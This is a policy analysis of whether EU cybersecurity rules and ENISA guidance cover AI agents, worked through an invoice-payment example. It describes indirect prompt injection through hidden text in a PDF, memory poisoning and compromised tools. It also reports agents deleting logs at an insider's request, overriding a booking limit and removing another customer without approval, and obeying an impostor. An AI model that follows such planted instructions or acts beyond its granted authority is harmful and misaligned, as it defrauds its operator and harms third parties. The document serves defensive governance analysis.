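# Does EU cybersecurity guidance cover AI agents and multi-agent systems?

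## AI agents, the threats to them, and how EU cybersecurity rules are organised

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write code and pay invoices. This work requires access that an attacker would want, and an agent can do damage with that access even when nobody attacks it. Between 2019 and 2024, the European Union adopted more than 300 legal acts that mention cybersecurity, according to *ENISA* (2025), a review of the EU's cybersecurity agency by the think tank Interface. How far those acts and the related official advice protect an organisation that runs agents depends on how agents work and what can go wrong with them.

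### One task, step by step

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical finance agent that extracts data from a PDF invoice, checks it against the purchase order, routes the invoice for approval and triggers the payment. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The model cannot open a mailbox or move money itself, so it takes turns with ordinary software that can.

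Suppose an employee types "process today's invoices". The surrounding software passes this request to the model, along with a description of each available tool. The model writes a plan: read the mailbox, find the matching order, compare the amounts, get approval, pay. Then it writes a tool call, which is a request in structured text for other software to carry out. This first call names the mailbox function and requests unread messages with attachments. The software runs the function, using a login that the company set up for the agent, and adds the result, a €4,200 invoice from a furniture supplier, to the text the model works from. The model then queries the purchasing database. If the order there is for €3,900, the plan changes, and the model may draft an email to the supplier instead of a payment. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is done or a person has to approve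 something.

*Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview published by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes the same cycle and adds memory. Users can give the agent facts to keep, and the model can also infer facts from a conversation and store them without being asked. In Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026), Juhan Lepassaar, the head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes agents as software that uses language models in repeated cycles until it reaches a goal set by people.

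An AI agent is more than the model inside it. Nannini and colleagues strictly distinguish the two because EU law can give different duties to the company that trains the model, the company that builds the agent on top of it, and the company that runs the agent, for example in its accounts department. These may be three separate companies.

Now the company adds a second agent. The original agent still reads and checks invoices, but instead of paying them, it sends a message ("invoice 1187 approved, pay €4,200 to this account") to a payment agent that holds the bank login. Two or more AI agents that pass each other messages, tasks or data form a multi-agent deployment. The split is safer in some ways, since the agent that opens strangers' PDFs can no longer access the bank account. But the payment agent never sees the invoice, so if a message is wrong, the payment will be wrong too.

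Larger deployments can be harder to survey. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Terminology varies between organisations. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* records a similar usage and notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition. The Australian guide also uses "agentic AI" for a single agent.

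### Eight threats

An agent logs in to other systems with its own key, token or password. Security specialists call this a non-human identity, meaning an account or credential that software uses instead of a person. **Stolen or over-broad credentials** give an attacker everything the account can reach, so the standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against keys that never change and keys that several agents share.

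**Flaws in the ordinary software around the agent** include bugs in the mail connector, the purchasing database or the server they run on. An intruder can exploit one of these without touching the model. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that AI systems are information systems and have all the usual security problems of such systems.

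Agents also depend on third-party components. An attacker can introduce **compromised tools and components** by tampering with an add-on or by publishing a malicious one under a name similar to that of a trusted one. The model selects tools partly by their descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that it selects tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

**Indirect prompt injection** is an instruction hidden in content the agent reads, which the agent follows as if its user had given it. A fraudster could put white text on the white background of the PDF invoice, telling the agent to pay into a different account. The fraudster needs no password or software bug, because the company's request and the hidden instruction reach the model in the same stream of text.

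**Memory poisoning** means planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores and reuses in later sessions. The fraudster's sentence might cause the agent to save a note that the furniture supplier has changed banks. Deleting the email would not remove that note, which could still lead to a wrong payment months later.

**Harm within granted permissions** is damage an agent does using only the access its operator gave it, whether or not an attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

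**Spread between agents** occurs when a hostile instruction, an error or a bad practice passes from one agent to others. If the checking agent misreads €4,200 as €42,000, the payment agent may pay the larger sum. A hidden instruction can pass between them in the same way.

**Lost attribution** means that no one can tell which agent, person or organisation caused an action. The bank's records show that the payment agent's account sent the money. The cause may be the PDF, the checking agent, an old memory or the employee's vague request, and the company may have no log that links any of these to the payment.

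Several of these threats can occur in one incident. In another scenario from the Australian guide, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and inherits that agent's excessive access to finance systems. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted agent's account. Better vetting of tools, narrower access and better logs would each have helped at a different point, so it makes sense to examine the threats separately.

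Those scenarios are invented, and real events are harder to classify. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a press report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. No attacker was involved, so this looks like harm within granted permissions. But the assistant also booked classes beyond the permitted timeframe, so it may have bypassed a limit in the booking system. In that respect the case resembles a software flaw.

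Stolen credentials, software bugs and tampered components are old problems, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. But the same agencies concede that governance mechanisms designed for human actors "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. For example, the update agent passed the permission check because its account was allowed to delete the file, but the check did not cover whether anyone with authority wanted the file deleted.

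### ENISA and the force of EU rules

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, has existed since 2004, and the *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) sets its mandate. Interface lists eight areas of work under the Act, from training and exercises to research advice and international cooperation. The two that matter most to anyone running agents are issuing opinions, guidelines and best practices to help member states apply EU cybersecurity law consistently, and drafting candidate certification schemes for digital products and services. These schemes take effect only if the Commission adopts them.

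Newer laws have also given ENISA operational tasks. It maintains a European vulnerability database under the NIS2 Directive, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to set up the platform through which manufacturers report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty to report comes from the Act, and ENISA cannot fine a company or order it to change its systems. National authorities handle enforcement, as does the Commission for some rules on AI models. The member states and the Commission also help steer ENISA through their votes on its management board.

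The mandate may change because the EU is revising the Cybersecurity Act. Negotiations were still under way on 30 November, when Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that member states had apparently dropped a plan to designate foreign countries as cybersecurity risks.

The force of a text depends on its legal type:

- A regulation applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is one, and so is the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with the security of digital products.
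- A directive sets a result and leaves each member state to write a national law that achieves it. NIS2, which deals with cyber risk in organisations such as power companies and hospitals, is a directive. A company therefore answers to its own country's version, and the details can differ across a border.
- A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, requested by the Commission, that spells out how to meet a law's requirements. Companies may ignore it and prove conformity some other way. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a product that follows it gets a presumption of legal conformity. Until then the same text carries no such advantage.
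- Guidance is advice from a public body that does not itself create legal duties. ENISA's three-layer framework for AI security belongs here.

An auditor or a national authority may treat guidance as a description of good practice, but an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

### Three subjects that share a vocabulary

Official papers on "AI and cybersecurity" can cover different subjects. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, writing as members of ENISA's advisory group, use three categories that ENISA set out in December 2020. Securing AI systems means protecting the invoice agent itself. Defending with AI means using AI to protect something else, for example by having a model search the company's code for bugs. Defending against attackers who use AI means preparing for faster and more numerous attacks, which a company has to do whether or not it owns an agent.

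A document's title is often not enough to tell which of these subjects it covers. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) discusses AI agents and a European governance gap, but the agents it discusses carry out cyber operations. In July 2026, ENISA (2026) published recommendations for the "Frontier AI Era" to help authorities and defenders face attacks at machine speed. The Commission's action plan of the same month, available from the Council of the EU, calls advanced AI cyber capabilities a critical asset for the Union's security and focuses on defending with AI. Australia's agency has avoided some of this confusion by publishing a separate guide on each subject.

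The subjects partly overlap. A company that uses an agent to read its security logs is defending itself with AI, but an attacker can hide an instruction in those logs, so the agent needs securing like any other. Still, advice on surviving faster attacks does little to stop a company's own agent from paying a fraudster, so whether EU rules protect organisations that run agents is a question about securing AI systems.

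### The coverage test

A document can mention AI security on every page and leave a company no better protected against a particular threat. Four questions, put to one document and one threat at a time, bring out the difference:

1. Is the agent in scope? The document has to apply to the agent, to the organisation that runs it or to the company that supplies it.
2. Does the document name the threat, or use a term that plainly includes it?
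3. Does it specify a control that an outsider could check? "Take appropriate measures" fails here, because two inspectors could look at the same system and disagree.
4. Is it binding, so that somebody has a legal duty to apply the control?

Password theft is a fairly common threat and makes a simple test case. In its yearly Threat Landscape, ENISA (2026) points to the continued importance of credential compromise in fraud and phishing. Suppose the invoice agent logs in to the accounting program with a password, and a thief copies that password from a configuration file. Suppose also that a hypothetical EU regulation applies to every account on a company's systems, whether a person or a program uses it. The regulation lists credential theft among the risks a company must manage. It requires the company to replace the passwords of software accounts every 30 days and to accept logins to those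 accounts only from listed machines, and a national authority can fine companies that do neither.

All four answers are yes, so the imaginary regulation fully covers the stolen password. An inspector can check compliance by looking up the date of the last password change and trying to log in from an unlisted machine. Full coverage doesn't guarantee protection, because a company can still break the rule or a clever thief can get round it.

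If ENISA published the same paragraphs as advice, the fourth answer would become no, because a company would have good instructions but no duty to follow them. If the regulation asked only for "adequate protection of credentials", it would still be binding, but the third answer would become no. Coverage would be partial in both cases, but for different reasons and with different remedies.

Changing the threat matters just as much. If the imaginary regulation stays the same but the attacker is the fraudster who hid a sentence in the PDF instead of the thief, the agent is still in scope and the rule is still binding, but nobody has stolen a credential. The agent follows the rule by logging in from a listed machine with a fresh password, and still sends the money to the wrong account.

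## ENISA's reports on autonomous agents and on AI security, 2018 to 2023

ENISA's main texts on securing AI systems are a 2018 report on autonomous agents and a 2023 framework for AI in general. Both predate most of the agents that companies now run. Both are guidance, so the answer to the fourth question in the coverage test is no. They can still help an organisation if they cover the right threats and include controls it could choose to apply.

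### The 2018 report on autonomous agents

ENISA's *Towards a framework for policy development in cybersecurity* is a 21-page study of security and privacy in autonomous agents. It is dated December 2018, and ENISA put it online in March 2019. Most of the agents it covers are machines that move in the physical world, such as driverless cars, boats and aircraft, drones that deliver parcels or look for fires, and surgical robots. It also covers software agents such as Microsoft's Cortana, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri.

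ENISA defined an intelligent agent broadly, as software that carries out operations for a user or another program with some degree of independence. An invoice agent fits that definition. But ENISA expected agents to keep learning by adjusting their own neural networks while they worked, whereas an agent built on a large language model normally uses a fixed model and stores what it learns as text. An attacker would have to distort the training of the kind of agent ENISA expected in order to corrupt it, but one false note in memory may be enough to mislead an invoice agent.

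ENISA listed five security considerations:

- **Rogue or unauthorised agents.** A malicious agent can masquerade as a legitimate one. Developers should provide a way to confirm that an agent has authority for its tasks and that nobody has tampered with it.
- **Hijacking and misuse.** Software controls drones, vehicles and robots, and how vulnerable they are depends on how well the developer built and tested it. The developer should be able to show evidence of a secure and documented development process.
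- **Interference.** Researchers had attacked the sensors of self-driving cars without touching the cars. Providers should reduce a product's functions to the minimum it needs.
- **Transparency and accountability.** An agent's behaviour depends on its code, its training and what it perceives, so the manufacturer does not fully control it. The manufacturer should document the design, including how the components interact with each other and with outside services.
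- **Adherence to security principles.** Agents should be secure by design, by default and throughout their life cycle, and it should be possible to verify each of these.

ENISA based this list on requirements it had published in 2016 for buying secure digital products, which helps explain why nearly all the duties apply to whoever builds the agent. The list includes little advice for companies that buy an agent and connect it to, for example, their bank account.

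Interference is the item on the list closest to indirect prompt injection, because in both an outsider manipulates what the agent perceives without needing to break in. ENISA's remedy of removing unneeded functions would also help somewhat against prompt injection, since an invoice agent that can't change a supplier's bank details is less useful to a fraudster. But the agent has to read invoices, so the remedy wouldn't prevent malicious instructions in an invoice from reaching it.

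The study also makes a sensible remark about harm an agent can cause while acting within its permissions. ENISA called it "of paramount importance" to define the scope of an agent's operation and its permitted actions, and gave the example of a drone that should collect less data over houses than over a power plant. ENISA did not turn this into a control, such as a list of forbidden actions or a point at which a person must approve the next step.

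ENISA's study treats groups of agents as an engineering problem. It describes connected cars that work out their own crossing order at a junction without a traffic manager, and a method in which each agent collects the manoeuvres available to the others and picks a combination that suits the group. This method relies on truthful messages. Apart from a general warning about agents that masquerade as others, the study does not discuss what happens when a car sends a false message.

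ENISA recommended that the European Commission, other EU bodies and "stakeholders" promote security by design, exchange good practice and gradually develop baseline security requirements, which could then become technical specifications and standards. It also made a recommendation on ethics and human rights, and considered it unrealistic to write a dedicated law for every new technology. In the study, ENISA therefore mostly asks others to write controls for agents and supplies few of its own.

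### A claim about the 2018 report

Nannini and colleagues give a more flattering account of the study in a footnote. They credit it with a threat taxonomy of "identity spoofing, privilege escalation, data poisoning through memory" and say these threats correspond directly to the concerns of the draft European cybersecurity standard for AI systems.

ENISA's text describes agents that masquerade as legitimate agents, which is a case of identity spoofing. It does not mention privilege escalation, which means gaining more access than one was given, or memory poisoning. On privilege escalation, the closest match is where ENISA asks developers to ensure that an agent has authority for its tasks. On memory poisoning, it is ENISA's general demand that nobody can taint the agent during operation. Nannini and colleagues are right that ENISA recommended security by design.

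ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had not named two of the three main threats to agents. The mistake matters because the footnote gives the impression that the agency had identified them all years ago and that only the standard was missing.

### From agents to machine learning

ENISA's next reports were about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) described the life cycle of a machine-learning system and the assets to protect, such as data, models and software tools. ENISA recommended a toolbox of concrete measures against threats to AI, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA publishes report on AI cybersecurity challenges*. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) covered threats to the algorithms and the security controls that address them.

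The Commission then asked ENISA to help identify practices that went beyond machine learning. In response, Nineta Polemi and Isabel Praça wrote *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI*, published in June 2023. They judged that the two earlier reports did not fully cover the AI life cycle, the surrounding infrastructure or the supply chain. They also expected the technical standards for the planned AI Act to arrive late, and meant the framework's good practices to help in the meantime.

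### The premise and the six building blocks

Polemi and Praça treat AI systems as "cyber assets within an ICT infrastructure" (ICT is information and communications technology). An AI system is another company asset, like a database, and runs on servers and networks that already need protection. They say the company should secure those first, then add protections specific to AI. Polemi repeated the point in October 2023 in slides for a security conference, *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)*, under the heading "AI is part of the ICT".

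The framework divides an infrastructure into six blocks. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Block | Contents | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Physical assets | Servers, the office building |
| 2. Telecom | Networks and network equipment | The connection to the bank |
| 3. IT applications and technologies | Software, including AI systems | The agent, the accounting program |
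| 4. Services | Digital services | Online banking |
| 5. Data and data processes | Data used by the other blocks | Invoices, orders, the agent's stored notes |
| 6. Users and procedures | People, enterprises, smart objects, operating procedures | Employees, suppliers, the approval rule |

Polemi and Praça put AI systems in the third block, which suits a program that sorts images of defective parts. The invoice agent belongs there as software, but it also logs in to the purchasing database and requests payments, as employees in the sixth block do. The sixth block also includes "smart objects" such as connected devices, so an agent with its own login could be added without changing the diagram. Polemi and Praça did not put it there, though, and they set out no rules for software that acts as a user.

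The placement affects which protections a company applies. A company protects software by fixing bugs and restricting who can reach the server, and it manages users by limiting their rights and requiring a second signature on large payments. The invoice agent needs both, but a security team that thinks of it only as software may omit the second signature.

### The three layers

Layer I is ordinary cybersecurity. A company lists its assets, identifies the threats to each, estimates the risk and chooses countermeasures. Polemi and Praça also cover types of attacker, product certification and the relevant EU laws. For countermeasures, they refer the reader to established catalogues, including ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard on information security controls. The framework itself contains little detail, but an auditor could check many of the controls in those catalogues, so this layer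 is useful for familiar threats such as unauthorised access.

Layer II of the framework covers what is particular to AI. It opens with short descriptions of seven fields of AI, including one paragraph on multi-agent systems, which defines agents as autonomous entities that perceive their surroundings and can collaborate or negotiate with each other. It then states that machine learning and deep learning "undoubtedly pose the main challenges to security", and the specific threats it lists come from machine learning. It does not mention agents again. The list is surprisingly narrow for a framework that was supposed to go beyond machine learning.

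One passage in Layer II comes close to the present situation. Polemi and Praça warn about "no-code" tools, which let employees without technical training build AI models in minutes. They foresee people deploying thousands of pieces of AI software and call for strong auditing tools and policies to keep track of them. This advice would also suit a company whose staff set up their own agents. However, their concern was biased or opaque models, and they do not discuss what the software could log in to.

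Layer III adds practices for four sectors in which the authors found relevant guidelines: energy, health, cars and telecommunications. It has no section on finance. Much of the layer is a list of further reading. The section on cars is the most concrete, because it draws on a joint report by ENISA and the Commission's research centre that describes five attack scenarios. These include altered street signs, poisoned training data for recognising stop signs, and an attacker who intercepts messages to the car's planning module. The telecommunications section mentions chatbots and virtual assistants as a benefit for customer service but gives no guidance on securing them.

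### Five machine-learning threats and eight agent threats

Polemi and Praça name five main threats to machine learning. They take them, with their controls, from ENISA's 2021 report.

**Evasion** means making small changes to an input so that the model produces the wrong output. For example, an attacker might alter a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that the model classifies it as something else. The controls are tools that detect altered inputs, training on altered examples, and models whose weaknesses are harder to discover by studying a similar model.

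This resembles indirect prompt injection because both attacks arrive through the input. But the sentence in the fraudster's PDF is ordinary text, which the model reads correctly and then follows, so a detector for subtly altered images would find nothing. A developer can train a language model on hostile examples to ignore some hidden instructions, but the company that runs the invoice agent has usually rented the model and can't retrain it.

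Poisoning means altering the data or the model to change how the system behaves. Polemi and Praça recommend cleaning the training data, making the dataset as large as possible so that a few malicious samples matter less, assessing how exposed the model is, and maintaining the security of its components over time. None of these measures would detect a false note about a supplier's bank account in an agent's memory. Their final recommendations say that poisoning can happen at any stage of handling data, including use and storage. This could be read broadly to cover memory, but at that point they call for new methods and tools and don't specify a control.

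**Model or data disclosure** is a leak of the model's configuration or its training data. The remedies are access control, which also helps against stolen credentials, and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting all the data in one place. An agent can also leak data it has permission to read, for example by emailing a customer list to someone who asked for it in a hidden instruction.

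**Compromise of components** covers, for example, weaknesses in the open-source libraries that developers build systems from. Companies should evaluate these components and include them in their normal security operations. Of the five threats, this one applies best to agents. But the advice depends on having a list of components to check in advance, and some agents choose a tool during the task.

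**Failure or malfunction** includes crashes after a bad input or an unhandled error. The report recommends reducing bias, testing the system for the environment it will work in and making its decisions explainable. Testing might catch an agent that misreads €4,200 as €42,000, but it would not limit the payment if the error came up later. An agent that deletes logs on request hasn't crashed or malfunctioned in this sense.

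The table sets both ENISA texts against the eight threats to agents.

| Threat to agents | ENISA, 2018 | Polemi and Praça, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or over-broad credentials | Only a check that the agent has authority | Named as unauthorised access; controls in other catalogues |
| Flaws in ordinary software | Named; secure development | Named; controls in other catalogues |
| Compromised tools and components | Not named | Named for libraries, not for tools chosen during a task |
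| Indirect prompt injection | Not named; sensor interference is close | Not named; evasion is close |
| Memory poisoning | Not named | Not named; poisoning is close |
| Harm within granted permissions | A remark on permitted actions | Accidental threats named; no limit on actions |
| Spread between agents | Not named | Not named |
| Lost attribution | Accountability named; design documents | Accountability named; no log of agents' actions |

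The 2023 framework is strongest on the three old threats at the top. On lost attribution, Polemi and Praça list "loss of accountability" among the threats and include non-repudiation, which means that someone can't later deny what they did. But they don't give a rule that would let an auditor trace a payment from the bank account back to the agent, its instructions and the person who issued them.

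Some of these gaps are understandable, because ChatGPT was about six months old when the framework appeared and few companies were letting language models make payments. The gaps still affect anyone who relies on the framework now.

### What the national authorities answered

Polemi and Praça also surveyed national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI to learn which security requirements for AI already existed in the member states and how the authorities checked compliance. The questionnaire had 30 questions, 14 of them mandatory, on education, research and testing, cooperation, infrastructure and regulation. They received ten responses, though the EU has 27 member states.

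Two member states had guidance on managing security risks across the AI life cycle, and one offered organisations a self-assessment tool. One required public bodies and medium-sized and large companies to keep a register of their AI systems, with the safety measures for each. Three reported that AI incidents went through the normal cybersecurity procedures. None ran cybersecurity exercises specific to AI or described how they monitored whether outside suppliers met security requirements, although one mentioned that external companies did this work. No authority reported anything AI-specific on dynamic risk assessment, the report's highest priority. Several were waiting for direction from the AI Act.

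Polemi and Praça concluded that readiness was low and recommended repeating the survey periodically. The conclusion seems right for the ten authorities that answered, and the others may well have been no further along, since an authority with an AI security programme has more reason to fill in a form about it. Readiness was low in 2023 partly because the AI Act was still a proposal and the authorities had no AI-specific duties to enforce. None of the 30 questions concerned agents, so the answers don't show whether any authority had thought about them.

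### The 139 practitioners

To show how common attacks on AI were, Polemi and Praça cite a study of 139 people who work with machine learning. They report evasion attacks at 2.1% and poisoning at 1.4%, call these numbers marginal, and say most attacks concerned the ICT infrastructure. If that were correct, it would be good evidence for securing the infrastructure first.

The percentages represent three people who reported evasion and two who reported poisoning. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, and 24 said they had. One evasion report was about job applicants who spammed a recruitment system. The other two were about image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted were deliberate attacks. One poisoning report was vague,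 and the other involved workers who feared automation and sabotaged the data they were supposed to label.

Of the other 19 people, four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed had nothing to do with machine learning, and nine gave no usable description. So ten of the 24 cases were probably ordinary security incidents, which is more than the five machine-learning cases but isn't "most".

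Another part of the survey supports the framework better. Before mentioning any particular attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges. The answers included 35 mentions of conventional security problems, such as access control and the software supply chain, and 21 of attacks on machine learning, so practitioners in 2022 did worry more about conventional security. But the survey can't show how often anyone attacks an agent with access to email and a bank account, because the researchers recruited many participants through direct messages in online communities and asked about attacks on trained models.

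### Were new standards and laws unnecessary?

Near the end of Layer I, Polemi and Praça wrote that "No new standards or legislative instruments are needed". They saw a lack of targeted guidelines, best practices and tools for evaluating AI security.

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. In June 2023 the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act were still proposals, and the authors welcomed both. They also listed several AI standards that were under development, and four months later Polemi told a conference that a European standard on AI risk management was in preparation. They presumably meant the more modest and more plausible claim that nothing was needed beyond what was already under way.

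Even so, the framework contains some evidence against that claim. According to the framework, nobody had yet developed evaluation methods to support certification schemes for AI products. Its closing chapter adds that "Traditional methodologies and tools are not efficient" for systems that keep changing after deployment. Guidelines might fill those gaps, but certification needs an agreed set of requirements to test against, which is very close to a standard. In 2018, ENISA itself had wanted baseline requirements for agents to become standards.

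The best argument in ENISA's favour is that many of the security problems with agents are familiar. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a September 2026 survey of threats to agents, lists stolen access tokens, malicious updates and compromised software dependencies. A company that had followed Layer I properly would be better protected against all of them. Even some attacks that look new have a familiar remedy, such as checking a user's identity. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent detected an impostor by checking the user's account number, but later obeyed one who tried a similar trick in a new private channel. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission likewise calls existing cybersecurity laws a "solid framework" that can withstand new threats if implemented effectively. The Commission proposed those laws, so its view is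 not independent evidence.

The method in Layer I, in which a company lists its assets and rates the threats to each one, is hard to apply to tool-using agents. A supplier's PDF would rank near the bottom of the list and the bank account near the top. But the invoice agent connects them, so whoever controls the text of the PDF may be able to influence the payment. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), another survey of agent security, uses an old term for this, the "confused deputy", in which an attacker without access manipulates the input to a program that has access so that the program acts on the attacker's behalf.

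A risk analyst could deal with this within the existing framework by listing what each agent can read and change, then assessing every combination. Nannini and colleagues also identify the need to restrict an agent's privileges outside the model. For the invoice agent, this could mean that the payment software rejects any new bank account until an employee has confirmed it, regardless of the model's output. An auditor can test such a rule in a few minutes. ENISA's framework does not contain this rule, although it would not require a new law.

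Polemi and Praça were right that guidelines were needed, as their own framework shows. Detailed advice on agents would change the answers to the second and third questions of the coverage test, on naming threats and specifying controls. It could not create a legal duty, so whether existing and planned laws were enough, as they believed, depends on what those laws require of the companies that build and run agents.

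### The framework since 2023

ENISA does not appear to have revised or replaced the framework as of December 2026. Its *AI Policy* (June 2026) has the closest title, but it governs the agency's own use of AI tools for tasks such as research, editing and writing code. ENISA's July 2026 recommendations on machine-speed attacks cover a different subject.

The agency has had other priorities. In the foreword to its programme for 2026 to 2028, ENISA (2025) emphasises help with applying NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, along with certification, vulnerability reporting and crisis management. Its technical guidance on NIS2 is part of that work and is tied to duties organisations already have.

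## NIS2: agents inside an organisation that must manage cyber risk

Unlike ENISA's advice, NIS2 creates legal duties. The directive, officially *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), requires organisations in listed sectors to manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, but it covers some, such as telecoms operators, domain-name registries and central government bodies, whatever their size.

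Suppose an electricity distributor has 600 employees. Electricity distribution is on the directive's list, and a company of that size counts as an "essential entity", the stricter of its two categories. The distributor runs three agents. A mail agent reads messages from suppliers and extracts their invoices, a matching agent compares each invoice with the purchase order, and a payment agent holds the bank login and releases the money.

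The directive's definition of a network and information system includes any device that runs a program to process digital data, along with the data it stores. This covers the agents and the notes in their memory, so the answer to the first question of the coverage test is yes. The duties fall on the distributor and depend on its sector, so a chain of furniture shops could run the same three agents and have no duties under NIS2.

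Member states may make these duties stricter, and writing them into national law can take time. For example, NCSC Ireland's *NIS2 Draft Risk Management Measures Guidance* describes obligations that take effect in Ireland only once a National Cybersecurity Bill becomes law.

The EU may also amend the directive. The Commission proposed targeted changes in January 2026, alongside its revision of the Cybersecurity Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, *NIS 2 Directive*, is labelled "Omnibus" after a package of changes to several digital laws. The EU's consolidated text lists a correction from December 2023 but no amending act, so the duties described here appear to be unchanged.

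### From ten headings to checkable controls

Article 21 of the directive requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* calls the article's ten-point list a minimum. The right-hand column applies each point to the distributor.

| Measure | Example for the three agents |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis and security policies | Assess what happens if the agents pay the wrong account |
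| Incident handling | Decide who can stop the payment agent, and how |
| Business continuity and crisis management | Keep a way to pay suppliers by hand |
| Supply chain security | Set security terms for the company that supplies the agents |
| Secure purchasing, development and maintenance | Fix bugs in the mail connector |
| Checks on whether the measures work | Try to exceed the payment limit |
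| Basic cyber hygiene and training | Train the employees who approve payments |
| Cryptography | Protect the agents' keys and messages |
| Staff security, access control and asset management | List the agents and restrict their accounts |
| Multi-factor authentication and secure communications | Protect the administrators' logins |

The list is binding, but it fails the third question of the coverage test because it doesn't specify controls that an outsider could check.

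*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) is much more specific. It applies to digital businesses such as cloud companies, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and firms that manage other companies' IT. It would bind a cloud company that hosts the distributor's agents, but not the distributor itself, whose detailed duties come from national law. It's still a useful guide to what the ten headings could mean in practice.

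ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025), published on 26 June 2025 (ENISA, 2025), follows most of the regulation's requirements with advice and examples of evidence. For instance, the regulation requires companies to protect their logs from unauthorised changes, and Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest encrypting the logs, restricting access to them and recording every change. An inspector could then ask to see those settings. Moulinos and Theocharidou stress that the advice is not binding and that national authorities decide how much evidence to demand. They also expect organisations outside the regulation to find it useful, which would include the distributor.

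### What the texts contain about AI and software accounts

The regulation doesn't mention AI. The guidance's chapters on risk management, incidents, business continuity and suppliers mention it twice in total. Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest giving higher priority to risks from emerging technologies, "such as AI systems producing unexplainable or non-compliant decisions". They also suggest using machine learning to reduce false alarms in security monitoring. Neither remark is about outsiders manipulating an agent, and these chapters contain no advice on prompt injection or memory poisoning.

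NIS2 uses technology-neutral terms, so it doesn't need revising for every new kind of software. But each company must work out for itself that, for example, an invoice read by an AI agent can contain an attack.

Non-human identities are covered better, although the regulation never uses the term. Companies must control access by "network and information systems" as well as by people, and the preamble gives applications as an example. Under the guidance, a company ending a supplier relationship should make sure that "service accounts", a common name for accounts that software uses, are deactivated. If the distributor changed its agent supplier, this would close the old agents' logins.

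### The inventory and the accounts

The regulation requires a company to keep a complete, up-to-date inventory of its assets and a traceable record of changes to that inventory. The distributor would have to list its agents, but it could choose the level of detail, and a single entry called "invoice automation" might be enough. The preamble suggests recording an identifier, an owner, a location and the date of the last update. It doesn't mention what an agent can read and change, which is what a security team most needs to know.

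A better starting point is the inventory of an agent's external actions that the law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026). It covers the data the agent processes, the systems it connects to and the decisions it influences. For the mail agent, such an inventory would show that anyone who knows the invoice address can send text that the agent will read.

Access control is the part of the regulation that works best for agents. It requires a unique identity for each system, least privilege, separation of duties, a register of access rights and new credentials at set intervals. In the distributor's case, the mail agent could read only one mailbox. The matching agent could read purchase orders but not edit them. The payment agent could pay approved invoices but not add a supplier's bank account. An inspector can compare these limits with the register and test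 them by trying a forbidden action. Mishcon de Reya observes that companies routinely give agents far wider access than any single task requires, a practice the rule addresses.

Separation of duties is harder to judge. The distributor's three agents each have their own account, which formally separates their duties, but if the payment agent pays whatever the matching agent approves, nobody has independently checked the payment. A rule on network security is also limited here. It requires trusted channels between systems, which identify the sender and protect messages from changes on the way, but such a channel would still deliver a false approval sent by the real matching agent.

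The regulation also assigns responsibility differently for people and software. It defines a "user" as a natural or legal person with access to the company's systems, so an agent is not a user. A company must link each user's identity to a single person, but for a system's identity it only has to "ensure oversight". If the payment agent sends money to the wrong account, the register shows which agent did it, but no rule requires the company to name a person who answers for that agent's actions. The preamble suggests recording an owner in the inventory, which would help, but this is not required.

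### Suppliers and tools

Suppose the distributor rents its agents from a software company, which rents the language model from an AI developer. The regulation lists terms that contracts with suppliers should include where appropriate. Under these terms, the software company would have to report incidents that put the distributor at risk, fix vulnerabilities, accept audits and hold its subcontractors to security requirements. These terms add to any duties the software company has as a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act.

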